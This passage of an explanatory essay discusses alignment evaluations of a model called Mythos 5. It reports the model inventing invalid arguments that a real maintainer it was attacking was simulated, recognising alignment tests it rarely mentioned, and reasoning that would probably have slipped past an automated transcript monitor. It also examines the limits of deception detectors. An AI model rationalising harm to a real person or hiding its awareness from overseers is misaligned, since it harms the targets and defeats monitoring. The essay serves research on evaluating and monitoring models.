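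Mythos 5's explanations were worse than its predictions. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human developers who use Claude keep such files too. It sometimes cited the year, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although the year was correct. At other times it reasoned that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never involve attacking one.

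Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task acceptably. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the maintainer was real. Arguments that the maintainer was real were therefore likely to be reasonable, and bad arguments would tend to support the opposite conclusion even if the model had no bias. A fairer test would include a maintainer who really was part of the exercise, and a task that the model could complete only if the target were real. If the model's mistakes then favored whichever conclusion let it finish the task, the case for motivated reasoning would be strong.

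Two other findings support the researchers' interpretation better. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. As the run went on, it also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence for this had not become stronger.

### Reading the visible reasoning

A model produces its visible reasoning while acting, which gives that reasoning an advantage over answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it crucial to their investigation. Without it, they could not have distinguished models that held back on principle from models that met an obstacle. But the reasoning, like the answers, comes from the system under suspicion.

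An agent's written reasoning is most useful as evidence when it contains something incriminating. If an agent writes that it will disguise a malicious file and then disguises one, an engineer has good reason to rule out carelessness. The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence. Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned an alignment test while working, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the model could clearly identify a test even though its reasoning rarely mentioned one.

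Reasoning can also mislead a reader even when it contains no plan to mislead. If a model reasons its way to the conclusion that its victim is imaginary, the attack looks harmless in the transcript. Anthropic concluded that its monitor, an automated system that reviews transcripts after a run, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning justified what it did. Taraz and colleagues saw something similar in an everyday office task, where agents often acknowledged evidence against their claims but still concluded that the claims were not false. Taraz and colleagues treat visible reasoning only as supporting evidence, and judge deception by comparing an agent's statements with the information it had.

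Tools that read a model's internal activity cannot yet reliably replace follow-up tests. Gupta and colleagues tried two deception detectors on text that was honest by design, such as open sarcasm and an actor rehearsing a liar's lines, and both often flagged it as deceptive.

Visible reasoning may also become less informative. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that future models could be harder to monitor if they more often justify harmful actions with invalid arguments. Models could also become harder to monitor if they solved more problems without writing out their reasoning, or became better at controlling what it shows.

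An engineer can still use the model's written reasoning to make predictions and test them. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 wrote that it could not get past GitHub's check against automated sign-ups, and it dropped the attack. If the check was the real reason, the model should go through with the attack when she reruns the exercise without the check. If it still doesn't, its behavior shows that the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.
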